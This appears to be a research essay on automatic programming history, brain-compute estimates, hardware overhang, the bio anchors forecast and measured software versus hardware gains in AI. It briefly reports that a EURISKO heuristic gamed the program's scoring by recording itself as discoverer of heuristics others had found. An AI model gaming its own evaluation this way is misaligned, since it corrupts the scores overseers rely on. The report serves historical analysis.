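By the mid-1970s many researchers had decided that automatic programming systems lacked knowledge, and they began writing it down. One of the resulting systems, PECOS, had about 400 rules for implementing things like sets and lists. David Barstow, who built it, then went to work for the oil-services company Schlumberger, where he found that these rules contained the wrong knowledge, or at least not enough of the right kind.

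Barstow's *A Perspective on Automatic Programming* examined one company's programs for interpreting borehole measurements, each 50 to 200 pages of FORTRAN. About a quarter of the code did the central calculation. The rest handled special situations, such as a result that put more than 100% water in the rock's pores. The algorithms were easy, but the programs were hard to write because programmers had to know so much about rocks and instruments, and that knowledge kept changing.

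One of his examples shows why calculation couldn't fill the gap. An analyst wants the proportions of several minerals and fluids, and has seven equations in seven unknowns, which can be solved mathematically. But an experienced analyst knows that two of the equations are only rough approximations, and so works out the solid part of the rock without them. That leaves four equations in five unknowns, which has no unique solution. The analyst also knows that silt is essentially ground-up quartz, so the two remaining instruments respond to both in the same way. Treating them as one material gives four equations in four unknowns. Neither fact is in the original seven equations, so a faster computer would not have improved the answer.

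Barstow's team built a working system, φ0, which ran on a Xerox workstation. In seconds or minutes, it turned an analyst's equations into a program that would have taken the analyst hours or days to write. Hardly anyone used it. It could handle only equations, and analysts also wanted to specify the order of steps and what to do under certain conditions, such as when a reading was too high.

Rich and Waters thought such disappointments came from the goal itself. People wanted a system that ordinary users could talk to, that worked in any field, and that needed no human help. A brief request makes sense only to a listener who knows the subject, so a system with all three features would have to be an expert in everything, and they saw no sign that AI was close to that. Every project therefore gave up one of the three. φ0 gave up generality. Their own project at MIT, the Programmer's Apprentice,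 gave up full automation and tried to assist a programmer instead. According to *Towards a Programmer's Apprentice (Again)*, this approach depended on keeping the reasons for each design decision, but programmers found writing them down a burdensome and thankless interruption.

In *A 15 Year Perspective on Automatic Programming*, Balzer (1985) placed the difficulty earlier in the process. The system needed a way to acquire a high-level specification as well as an automatic compiler for it. That diagnosis has held up well. It also makes compute look irrelevant, and I think most people in the field would have agreed in 1985.

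### EURISKO and genetic programming

Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, from the early 1980s, was the first well-known program to work on its own methods. It stored its heuristics (rules of thumb for finding interesting ideas) in the same form as everything else it reasoned about, so it could alter them. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* lists the program's reported successes, including a wargame championship and good designs for integrated circuits. Players of the wargame designed fleets of spaceships on a fixed budget, and EURISKO tested designs in simulated battles for more than a thousand hours of computer time. Lenat regularly reviewed the results and removed heuristics that looked bad. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the victory and the program 40%.

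It is hard to say more about how well EURISKO worked, because Lenat refused requests for the source code, and copies turned up in a Stanford archive only after his death in 2023. In 1983, Lenat and John Seely Brown argued that an earlier program, AM, had made mathematical discoveries because it altered very short pieces of Lisp. Lisp is so close to mathematics, they said, that a small random change often gives another meaningful concept. EURISKO's heuristics were longer, and random changes to them mostly gave nonsense until Lenat redesigned the language they were written in. The scoring of heuristics was also flawed, and one heuristic reached a high value by recording itself as the discoverer of useful heuristics that other heuristics had found.

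Lenat's report for Xerox, *The Nature of Heuristics*, gives three conditions for programs of this kind to work: the program can observe data, its world does not change abruptly, and that world does not change too fast. He thought the first was the most restrictive, because very few fields let a program gather data automatically. A wargame does, so more compute would have allowed more simulated battles and produced better fleets, but it would not have helped much elsewhere. Lenat concluded that programs needed common sense first, and in 1984 he began a project called Cyc to enter it by hand.

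Genetic programming, the evolutionary search method that John Koza developed from the late 1980s, has already had a more than thousandfold increase in computing speed. Koza estimated that his hardware became about 13,900 times faster between 1987, when he began on a Lisp machine, and 2002, when he was using a cluster of 1,000 Pentium processors. Over that period, he went from solving toy problems to producing 36 results that he counted as competitive with human work. Twenty-one of these infringed or duplicated existing patents, and two were patentable new inventions.

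This is the best evidence from the early systems that hardware was the limit, although Koza also improved his methods over the same years. The evidence also comes from a special kind of task. Many of the results were electrical circuits and controllers, for which a simulator can precisely score a design that only partly works. Michael O'Neill and Lee Spector, two leading researchers in genetic programming, concluded in 2019 that most of the field's successes had not come from automatic programming, and urged their colleagues to return to it. Progress on ordinary software had been much slower. In 2015, a system that Spector helped build was run a hundred times on each of 29 exercises from introductory programming courses, with about 300,000 candidate programs per run, and solved 22 of them at least once.

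### FlashFill and other narrow synthesisers

Sumit Gulwani of Microsoft described FlashFill in 2011, and it shipped with Excel 2013. Like φ0, it works only in a narrow domain. That limitation made φ0 fail, but FlashFill's domain was better chosen. A user types "J. Smith" next to "John Smith", and FlashFill writes a small program that does the same for the rest of the column. It usually needs only one or a few examples and a fraction of a second on an ordinary PC. Gulwani had designed a language for rearranging text that was small enough to search quickly and large enough for most of what people asked about on Excel help forums. FlashFill can't write programs outside that language, and since it already answers at once, a faster computer would help only if someone first designed a larger language.

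Later attempts to widen the range did not get far. Communications of the ACM's *Your Wish Is My CMD* reported on the field shortly before language models changed it. DeepCoder, a 2017 system from Microsoft Research, used a neural network to guess which functions a program would need, and handled only the simplest problems from programming competitions. PlinyCompute, part of an $11 million project, could not write more than 50 or 60 lines. Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the researchers behind it, said that neural networks were "definitely not able to do tasks like programming end to end". Others expected full automation to take decades. They also complained of a shortage of data, because very little of the code on the internet was labelled with what its author had wanted it to do.

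### Codex and AlphaCode

The labels turned out to be unnecessary. OpenAI's Codex, published in 2021, was a language model with 12 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). OpenAI trained it first on general text and then on 159 gigabytes of Python from 54 million public repositories. To test it, the researchers wrote 164 small problems, each with the start of a function and a description in English. Codex solved 28.8% of them on the first attempt. Given a hundred attempts per problem, it produced at least one correct solution for 70.2%. GPT-3, the general model Codex was built from, solved none, so the improvement came entirely from the training on code.

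When a description chained simple steps together, each extra step cut Codex's success rate by a factor of two or three. If the factor is 2.5, making a thousand times as many attempts would make up for seven or eight extra steps, provided there is a way to pick out a correct one.

AlphaCode, which DeepMind published in 2022, took this approach to an extreme. For each programming competition problem, which required devising an algorithm as well as writing code, it wrote up to a million programs. It ran them on the example tests in the problem statement, which eliminated about 99%, then grouped the rest by how they behaved and submitted at most ten. In ten contests on the website Codeforces, it ranked on average in the top 54.3% of entrants, slightly below the middle. By DeepMind's own figures, a thousandfold increase in attempts, from 1,000 programs per problem to a million, raised the share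 of problems solved in one set from 21% to 34%. This is a real gain, but few users would pay for the extra computing. Later systems did much better with far fewer attempts, mainly because their models were better.

### Reading the cases together

Before 2020, faster computers alone would have helped Koza a great deal, Friedberg and Green somewhat, and compilers, Simon, Barstow and FlashFill hardly at all. Most of the systems that failed lacked either knowledge or a score that rose as a program got closer to working. The field up to that point might be called software-limited.

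I don't think that is quite right, because the knowledge these systems lacked turned out to be something that compute could buy. Codex knew a little about most of the subjects people write programs about, which is what Rich and Waters had thought hopeless, and it got there by training on an enormous amount of text. OpenAI put the compute at hundreds of petaflop/s-days for the general training and a similar amount for the code. (One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day.) Taking "hundreds" as 200 each time gives about 3.5 × 10^22 operations. Earlier machines would have needed the following times, ignoring the fact that the older ones could not even have stored the model:

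| Computer | Operations per second | Time to train Codex | Time with 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 704 (1954) | 12,000 | 90 billion years | 90 million years |
| Cray-2 (1985) | 1.9 × 10^9 | 580,000 years | 580 years |
| ASCI White (2000) | 4.9 × 10^12 | 230 years | 12 weeks |

So when Balzer was writing, a thousandfold increase would still have been far too small for this method. By 2000 it would have been enough, at least on the fastest computer in the world. But the transformer, the kind of neural network Codex uses, dates from 2017, and GitHub, the source of its training code, opened in 2008. None of the idea, data or hardware that Codex needed existed in usable form in 1985.

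More programming effort on the approaches then available wouldn't have produced a general automatic programmer sooner. People spent well over a thousand person-years entering knowledge into Cyc by hand, and it didn't lead to one. The claim that AI was held back by software can mean that it needed more work on existing approaches, or that it needed an approach nobody had thought of. These cases support only the second meaning.

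These systems are also a small and lopsided sample. They are the ones people still remember, which leaves out the many that failed quietly and dull successes such as database systems that work out how to fetch the data a user describes. Most explanations for the failures come from the builders, who had reasons to prefer some explanations over others. Apart from Koza's hardware and AlphaCode's attempts, the answers to the thousandfold question are judgments about experiments that nobody ran.

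The lesson also depends heavily on when the history ends. Someone writing in 2015 would have ended with FlashFill and concluded that automatic programming works in narrow domains with carefully designed languages. The experts who spoke to Communications of the ACM shortly before Codex appeared drew roughly that conclusion from much the same history.

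## Estimates of the hardware that intelligence needs

The history of automatic programming gave nobody a way to tell in advance how much compute would be enough. Some researchers therefore turned to the human brain, the one known example of general intelligence, and estimated how much calculation it does. They used the estimate in an argument with three premises:

1. The brain does work equivalent to some number of computer operations a second.
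2. Computers of that speed will be cheap by some date.
3. Once they are cheap, people will write human-level AI for them within a few decades.

If all three premises hold, hardware determines when capable AI arrives. Critics have mostly attacked the third premise, because having a fast computer doesn't mean knowing how to program it to think.

### Figures from the brain

Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, held that the growth of computing power paces the arrival of intelligent machines. Hans Moravec was a roboticist, and his estimate in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) starts from the retina, because robot vision programs do a similar job:

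1. The retina reports edges and movements at about a million points, roughly ten times a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes about 10^14.

The third step is the weak one, because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful calculation per cubic centimetre as the retina. Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that in the 1980s he had scaled up by the number of neurons instead and got 10^13. His first estimate, in the 1970s, counted switching operations and came to 10^12.

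Moravec checked his 1998 estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed moves as fast as a general-purpose computer running 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But chess strength is a poor measure of the hardware in a brain, because nobody had measured that efficiency, and by 2009 a program on a mobile phone was playing at grandmaster level while examining about 10,000 times fewer positions a second than Deep Blue.

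The inventor Ray Kurzweil instead multiplied the brain's 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. Moravec's figure is 200 times lower because he estimated what an efficient program would need to do the same job as a group of neurons, without simulating each one. According to Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to reach his figure in 2023.

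Nvidia's B200, an accelerator chip that data centres began installing around 2025, can do about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second. If one of these counts as one of Moravec's instructions, which is generous to the chip, the comparison looks like this:

| Estimate | Operations a second | Brains per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1970s | 10^12 | 2,000 |
| Moravec, 1980s | 10^13 | 200 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | 20 |
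| Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 | 0.1 |

Moravec estimated the brain's memory at 100 terabytes, allowing one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses. The chip holds about 0.19 terabytes, so it matches 20 brains in speed but has only about a five-hundredth of one brain's memory.

The second premise has held up well, at least in Moravec's version. In 2004 he expected a $1,000 computer to provide 10^14 operations a second by about 2030, and at roughly $35,000 a chip, that capacity costs under $2,000. Kurzweil's date was much too early, because $1,000 worth of this chip provides only about 1/350 of his figure.

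The third premise held up less well. According to Yudkowsky, Moravec projected in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach 10^13 operations per second. Supercomputers reached that speed in the early 2000s, but nobody had anything close to the software that human-level AI would need.

Moravec had a fair answer to the charge that decades of faster computers had done little for AI. By his account, the computers that AI researchers used stayed at about one million instructions a second (1 MIPS) until around 1990, because progress in chips had made those machines cheaper, not faster. Then researchers got 100 MIPS within a few years, and robots began to drive long distances on roads. His 1998 paper also matched other vision tasks to computer speeds, starting with following a white line at 1 MIPS. The pattern suggests that speed mattered, but methods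 changed too, as programs that learned from examples replaced hand-written ones.

### The view that ideas were missing

John McCarthy, who supervised Moravec's research at Stanford and coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought hardware was not the problem. McCarthy (2007) wrote in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* that the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". Moravec remembered him joking that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

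McCarthy's general reason was that when a computer needs a lot of calculation to do as well as a person, its programmers don't understand how to do the task efficiently. Chess programs made up for missing understanding with thousands of times as much calculation as a human player, or many millions of times in Deep Blue's case, and he expected better programs to need far less. The phone program of 2009 partly supports his view, but Go fits it less well. He blamed the weakness of Go programs on their inability to divide a position into parts, analyse each and then consider how they interact. Nobody wrote that skill into the programs that beat the best human players in 2016 and 2017, which learned from huge numbers of games on a great deal of hardware. So even if heavy calculation is a sign that programmers lack understanding, as McCarthy said, it can let them succeed without it.

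Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his work on virtual reality, argued in *One Half a Manifesto* (Edge, 2000) that software was getting worse. Under Moore's Law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Lanier described a "reverse Moore's Law", in which programs become slower and more bloated until they use up whatever the new chips provide. His new laptop needed all night to index its files, although it was far faster than the one that had done the job in an hour ten years earlier. He explained that many algorithms take much more than twice as long on twice as much data, that disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to disks, and that large programs accumulate old code whose parts don't quite fit together.

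Lanier also objected specifically to self-improving programs. Some people imagined a neural network that would grow until it could rewrite the operating system beneath it. In the Edge essay, he replied that in every known example, a layer of a system that can change quickly can't change very much. Germs soon evolve resistance to a drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls. This generalisation looks weaker now that agents have written a 13-million-line proof in 11 days, though they wrote it for a checker that people had designed and that didn't change.

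In *One Half an Argument*, his reply to Lanier on Edge, Kurzweil used speech recognition as an example of software progress. In 1985, $5,000 bought a program with a 1,000-word vocabulary that required a pause after each word. By the time he wrote, $50 bought one with a 100,000-word vocabulary that recognized continuous speech. He estimated that software development productivity doubled about every six years, while processor performance for a given price doubled every year. Over 30 years, those rates give factors of 32 and about a billion, so Kurzweil's figures support Lanier's claim that software lagged. The speech example doesn't show how much of the improvement came from software, because the later program also ran on a much faster computer.

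Kurzweil agreed that hardware was necessary but not sufficient. He expected the software to come from studying the brain region by region, and from methods such as neural nets, which can become complex without the brittleness of hand-written rules. He was right about neural nets, but detailed maps of brain regions have contributed very little to language models.

### Hardware overhang

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, asked what would follow if critics of the hardware argument were right. By "singularity" they meant an intelligence explosion. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarised the evidence: hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown about twentyfold, with no comparable jump in machine intelligence. Shulman and Sandberg suggested that AI needs rare insights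 and experiments that have to be done one after another, so 10,000 researchers working for a year probably can't beat 1,000 working for ten.

If the software for human-level AI is delayed, a project can run more copies of the AI when it arrives, because chips keep improving in the meantime. This effect is called hardware overhang. Suppose the computing power a project can afford doubles every year. If human-level AI arrives as soon as the project can run one copy, it can run two copies a year later and four the year after. If the software takes ten years longer, the project can run about 1,000 copies on the first day, and with a twenty-year delay, about a million. Salamon (2011) adds that a project could use the spare hardware to run an AI faster than a person thinks, instead of running more copies. The extra speed would matter if research is a sequence of steps, although it wouldn't shorten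 experiments that take a fixed time.

Sandberg concluded that an early arrival of capable AI would probably be gradual, because hardware growth would hold it back, and that a late arrival would probably be abrupt. He found it hard to see how anyone could argue consistently for a late but gradual arrival. An abrupt arrival would be more dangerous, because few people would be prepared, and whoever got there first would have a large advantage and little time for safety work.

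This reasoning assumes that running the first human-level AI takes nearly all the hardware its builders can afford. That fits a program that people write and then run, but not one that needs training. Suppose training takes 10^26 operations over 100 days. The project then needs computers that do about 10^19 operations a second. If running the finished system takes Moravec's estimate of 10^14 operations a second, the same computers can run about 100,000 copies when training ends. So there can be a large hardware overhang even if hardware determines when human-level AI arrives.

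The prediction of an abrupt change also depends on the last missing idea arriving all at once. When software improves in many small steps, as language models have, people use the spare hardware to run each weaker system in turn, and the effects arrive gradually over years.

### The biological anchors forecast

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, produced a much more careful version of the hardware argument. She asked when someone could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, sets out her method in a guide. She first estimated how much compute such training would take with the algorithms of 2020, using six comparisons with biology:

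| Anchor | Median estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| All the calculation a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% |
| All the calculation nervous systems did during evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

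The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are far too low. The "horizon" is the time it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. It may be a second for predicting the next word and years for running a company. With a longer horizon, each piece of training data takes more computation. Cotra considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds, and named the horizon's length as her largest uncertainty.

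The first row shows how much the figures depend on judgment. Thirty-two years (about a billion seconds) at 10^15 operations a second comes to 10^24 operations. Cotra's median is 10,000 times higher, partly because human-designed machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. For evolution, she assumed about 10^21 ancestors alive at any time, each doing as much calculation as a nematode, a tiny worm.

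She then estimated when that much compute would be affordable. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years, that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years, and that spending on one model would rise to at most 1% of the largest country's GDP. She estimated an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030 and a 47% chance before 2050. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

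Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected to the method itself. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he argues that any date depends on three things: how much compute will exist, how much people will know about building AI, and how much compute AI needs at each level of knowledge. He says only the first has a trend that can be extrapolated. He compares Cotra's reasoning to noticing that the brain runs on 20 watts and concluding that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He says a machine would use computation as differently from a brain as it uses energy, so the brain's total computation is almost no guide to how much AI needs.

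The comparison with watts goes too far, because training a neural network with more compute improves it fairly predictably, while supplying it with more electricity does not. Epoch AI also suggests a more modest use for the forecast, as a soft upper bound, because if brute force would work by a certain date, a cleverer method should work sooner.

Yudkowsky's other test is more damaging. He calculated that, at Cotra's rate of software progress, methods from 2006 should have been able to play professional-level Go with only 8 to 16 times as much compute as AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 program. Few people would believe this, because in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with several layers. New methods can make a task feasible that old ones couldn't do with any practical amount of compute, and a steady yearly reduction in the compute required doesn't capture this.

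Later data showed that the discount was also too small. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, draws on a 2025 review by John Crox. Cotra's forecasts of spending and the price of compute were close. But she had assumed that software efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, and the newer estimate was about 200%, a tripling. With some smaller corrections, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

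Reaching her middle anchors requires about a 10^12-fold increase in effective compute over GPT-3, the leading model of 2020. That takes 22 years at her rate and 12 years at the newer rate. Changing only the software figure gives about 13 years, so nearly all of the difference comes from software. When Crox put the newer rates into an updated version of the model, the result was 2030.

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major part of the forecast. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because it is a broader goal that researchers can't optimise for directly. The argument was reasonable, but she should have assumed faster progress instead.

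Astral Codex Ten gives Yudkowsky credit for expecting earlier dates, but notes that the paradigm change he thought likely has not happened. Progress came mostly from training on more compute with methods related to those of 2020. The correction doesn't confirm the anchors either, because nobody yet knows whether 3 × 10^34 operations, or a millionth of that, would have been enough with 2020 algorithms.

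### Why hardware and software are hard to separate

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that can make use of more compute, above all search and learning, eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers spent years encoding what experts know, and their programs then lost to simpler ones running on faster machines. Cyc, with its thousand person-years of hand-entered facts, also fits this pattern.

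Sutton's claim is about which software to write, though it may seem to show that hardware matters more. Enumerating programs from shortest to longest can use any amount of compute but makes almost no progress. Methods that turn more compute into steadily better results are rare, and someone has to invent them. Their value also depends on the available hardware. On a slow enough machine, a hand-written expert program performs better, so a researcher choosing by performance will choose it.

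Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, shows how that choice can mislead a whole field. She uses the term for cases in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is deep neural networks, which have many layers. She dates backpropagation, the standard way to train them, to 1963, and says researchers had combined it with a successful design for image recognition by 1989. Deep networks still took about three more decades to win wide acceptance.

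She attributes much of the delay to the central processors of ordinary computers. These handle complicated instructions well, but largely one at a time, and they can fetch data from memory only at a limited rate. Neural networks need vast numbers of simple multiplications that a machine could do at the same time. Specialised computers of the 1980s were mostly designed for Lisp and Prolog, the languages of rule-based AI. Graphics processors (GPUs), developed for video games, turned out to suit neural networks because they do many simple operations at once. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, other researchers did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

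Hooker thinks the available hardware still affects which research ideas succeed. A new chip takes two to three years and costs $30 million to $80 million to develop, so designers optimise for methods that are already commercially successful. Capsule networks, a newer design for computer vision, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on the accelerators that dominate AI research. If they run too slowly in an experiment, the reason may be the accelerator more than the design.

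These arguments make it doubtful that the credit for AI progress can be divided neatly between hardware and software. Researchers choose algorithms by trying them on the chips they have, and manufacturers design chips for the algorithms that succeeded. Operations per second is also too crude a measure of hardware, because it ignores which operations a chip does well. The test of doubling one input still makes sense for the next few months or years, but over several decades a change in one input also changes what people do with the other.

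### Chips in 1965 and algorithms in 1995

Two thought experiments make the dispute more concrete. In the first, researchers in 1965 receive as many B200 chips as they want and the tools to program them. Each chip is several hundred million times faster than the best computer they had.

Some of their methods would have gained little from these chips. Friedberg's learning machine would have needed perhaps a million hours for a two-part task. One of these chips could in principle do that in a fraction of a second and a three-part task in about two hours, but a four-part task would take about 60 years. Game-playing programs would have done far better. Arthur Samuel's draughts program had already learned by playing against itself in the 1950s, and more compute lets such a program play more games.

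Language would have taken much longer, mainly for lack of data. Typing in the 159 gigabytes of code that Codex trained on would take one typist about 4,400 years, and hardly any of that code existed yet. But the researchers could have tested ideas about neural networks very quickly. Methods for training several layers were already appearing in the 1960s, and people would have seen them work instead of abandoning them. Capable AI would probably have come well before the 2020s, though perhaps not until people had put enough text into computers.

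In the second experiment, researchers of 1995 receive today's algorithms but keep their own chips. The fastest computer of the time, Japan's Numerical Wind Tunnel, did about 1.7 × 10^11 operations a second, so training Codex on it would take about 6,500 years. In one year the machine could do about 5 × 10^18 operations, which by the usual rules of thumb is enough to train a model with 200 million parameters on four billion tokens of text. Such a model can write grammatical paragraphs and perhaps very short functions, but it is no use for programming.

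Modern algorithms would also lose part of their advantage at this scale. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, a transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older kind of network with 10^15 training operations, and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16.

The result changes if the researchers also receive a trained model. Some current models with about 1.5 billion parameters solve more of the problems used to test Codex than Codex did, and the Numerical Wind Tunnel could have run one at about 50 tokens a second. So a 1995 supercomputer could have run a fairly good automatic programmer, although no computer of the time could have trained it.

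McCarthy's claim was about still older machines. A typical computer of 1980 did about a million calculations a second, by Moravec's figures, and had a million bytes of memory. The model would be about a thousand times too large for that memory. Even if it fitted, the computer would need most of an hour for each token. McCarthy could still be right if there is a much smaller program that nobody has found.

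## Measured gains from software and from hardware

In some fields, researchers can run an old program on a new machine and credit the gain in speed to hardware, then run a new program on the same machine and credit the further gain to software. Doing this properly for language models would mean training a 2020 design at 2026 scale, which costs too much. Most estimates of software progress in language models therefore compare models that companies had already trained for other reasons.

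### Optimisation solvers and chess programs

Airlines and factories use optimisation solvers to find the best plan under a set of constraints. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020*, found that hardware had made these programs about 20 times faster over the period. On linear problems, better algorithms added another factor of 9, for a total of about 180. On problems where some answers must be whole numbers, such as how many aircraft to use, algorithms added a factor of 50, for a total of about 1,000. Over 19 years, the gains on these whole-number problems work out to 23% a year from software and 17% from hardware.

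These averages understate the software gain because they omit problems that the old solvers could not finish in any reasonable time. New solvers finish some of these in seconds, but the speed-up cannot be calculated without an old solving time for comparison.

Hippke (2020) estimated in *Measuring hardware overhang* that the modern chess program Stockfish, running on an ordinary desktop computer from 1994, would play as well as Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov three years later. Hippke put the software gain at about a factor of 100 in compute. Neural-network chess programs lose more of their strength on slow machines, so the size of the gain depends on which modern program is used in the comparison.

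The gain attributed to software also depended partly on hardware. Stockfish's developers test each proposed change in thousands of games on volunteers' computers, and keep it if the program wins more often. Nobody in 1994 had enough computing power for that, so people would have struggled to develop the algorithm then, even though a computer of the time could have run it.

Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) covered chess, Go, factoring large numbers and three other areas. It found that software had generally contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress as hardware had. That range is a useful starting guess for a field without better data.

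### How to infer the rate for language models

The simplest method is to fix a capability and see how much compute it took to reach it in successive years. One can do this with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, on which guessing scores 25%. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token of text, so GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, used 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or about 3.2 × 10^23 operations. The same formula gives the compute for two later models:

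| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 43.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | July 2023 | 8.4 × 10^22 | 45.3% |
| Phi-2 | December 2023 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 56.7% |

A little over three years after GPT-3, Meta's small model Llama 2 7B matched it with about a quarter of the compute, an efficiency gain of 1.5 times a year. Microsoft's Phi-2 beat GPT-3 after three and a half years with a fourteenth of the compute. That is a gain of at least 2.1 times a year, and more after accounting for Phi-2's higher score. The table doesn't show which model better represents the software of 2023. With so few points, the method can give absurd results, such as an estimate of 30,000 times a year that Epoch AI mentions.

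Another way to measure software progress is to compare models trained with similar compute and estimate how much more compute the older methods would have needed to match the newer score. Epoch AI does this with gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The model used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU. Based on how scores rose with compute among earlier GPT models, Epoch AI estimates that compute efficiency grew by a factor of 2 to 5 each year. Over five years, this means the 2020 recipe would have needed about 40 times the compute to match gpt-oss-20b at the low end of the range, and about 4,000 times at the high end.

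The other common approach fits one equation to many models at once. A typical version is

L = E + A / (N × a^t)^α + B / (D × b^t)^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the date in years. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and the fit sets A, B, α and β. The interesting numbers are a and b, the factors by which software makes each parameter and each token worth more every year. A year later, the same loss takes only N/a parameters and D/b tokens, and since compute is proportional to N × D, it falls by a factor of a × b. If a is 1.6 and b is 1.8, the yearly gain is about 2.9.

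Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted equations of this kind to more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), a gain of about 3 times a year (1.8 to 5.3). They also found that growth in compute contributed more than algorithms to the improvement over those years.

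*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this result with two others, a guess of about 4 times a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of about 3 times a year by Gundlach and colleagues, who took the fall in the price of running openly available models and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. The agreement between such different methods is encouraging, although two of the three depend on public information about models and the other is a guess by someone who can see private data.

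Loss on a fixed text is a narrow measure, and most tests of capability become too easy within a few years. To address this, Ho and colleagues placed many tests and models on one scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), linking the tests through models that had taken several of them. They estimated a software gain of about 6 times a year. Epoch AI's later best guess, which counts all training compute, is about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The published estimates that Epoch AI collected range from 1.1 to 300.

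### Set beside the growth in chips

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is growth of 2.5 times a year, down from about 6 times in 2023. Most of this growth comes from buying more chips. If the price of compute still halves about every two and a half years, as in Cotra's forecast, falling prices account for a factor of 1.3 a year and higher spending for the remaining factor of 1.9.

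Multiplying the two rates gives the growth in effective compute, if the compute used to train a model grows as fast as chip sales:

| Software estimate | Gain a year | Effective compute, growth a year | Software's share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of Epoch AI's interval | 2 | 5 | 43% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 7.5 | 55% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 15 | 66% |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | 25 | 72% |
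| High end of the interval | 50 | 125 | 81% |

Software contributes more than hardware on all but the lowest estimate. But the shares only measure how fast each input has been growing, so they don't show which one limits progress.

Chip sales are also only a rough measure of useful hardware. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that total capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, faster than chip sales measured in operations, largely because newer chips are better at running agents.

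### What could bias the estimates

Most of the fitted equations assume that every laboratory has equally good software at a given date. Parker Whitfill pointed out that this assumption can make the resulting estimates much too high or too low. According to Epoch AI, the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than one of its published estimates, which would mean a tripling every nine years instead of every year.

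A hypothetical example shows how the error arises. Suppose ten times the compute always adds 10 points to a test score, and tripling software efficiency has the same effect as tripling compute, which adds 4.8 points. Laboratory B uses ten times the compute of laboratory A and software that is 3 times as efficient, so it leads by 14.8 points. An analyst who assumes their software is equal concludes that tenfold compute adds 14.8 points. The next year, both laboratories use the same compute as before but triple their software efficiency, and their scores rise by 4.8 points. Using the inflated estimate of compute's effect, the analyst calculates that software efficiency improved by a factor of 2.1 instead of 3. If A had the more efficient software at the start instead, B would lead by only 5.2 points, and the same calculation would give a factor of 8.2.

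Companies can differ by far more than a factor of 3. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company, a small AI developer, matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. At a threefold gain per year, a factor of 50 is more than three and a half years of progress, yet the two companies were working at the same time. A single figure for "the software of 2026" doesn't mean much when companies differ this much.

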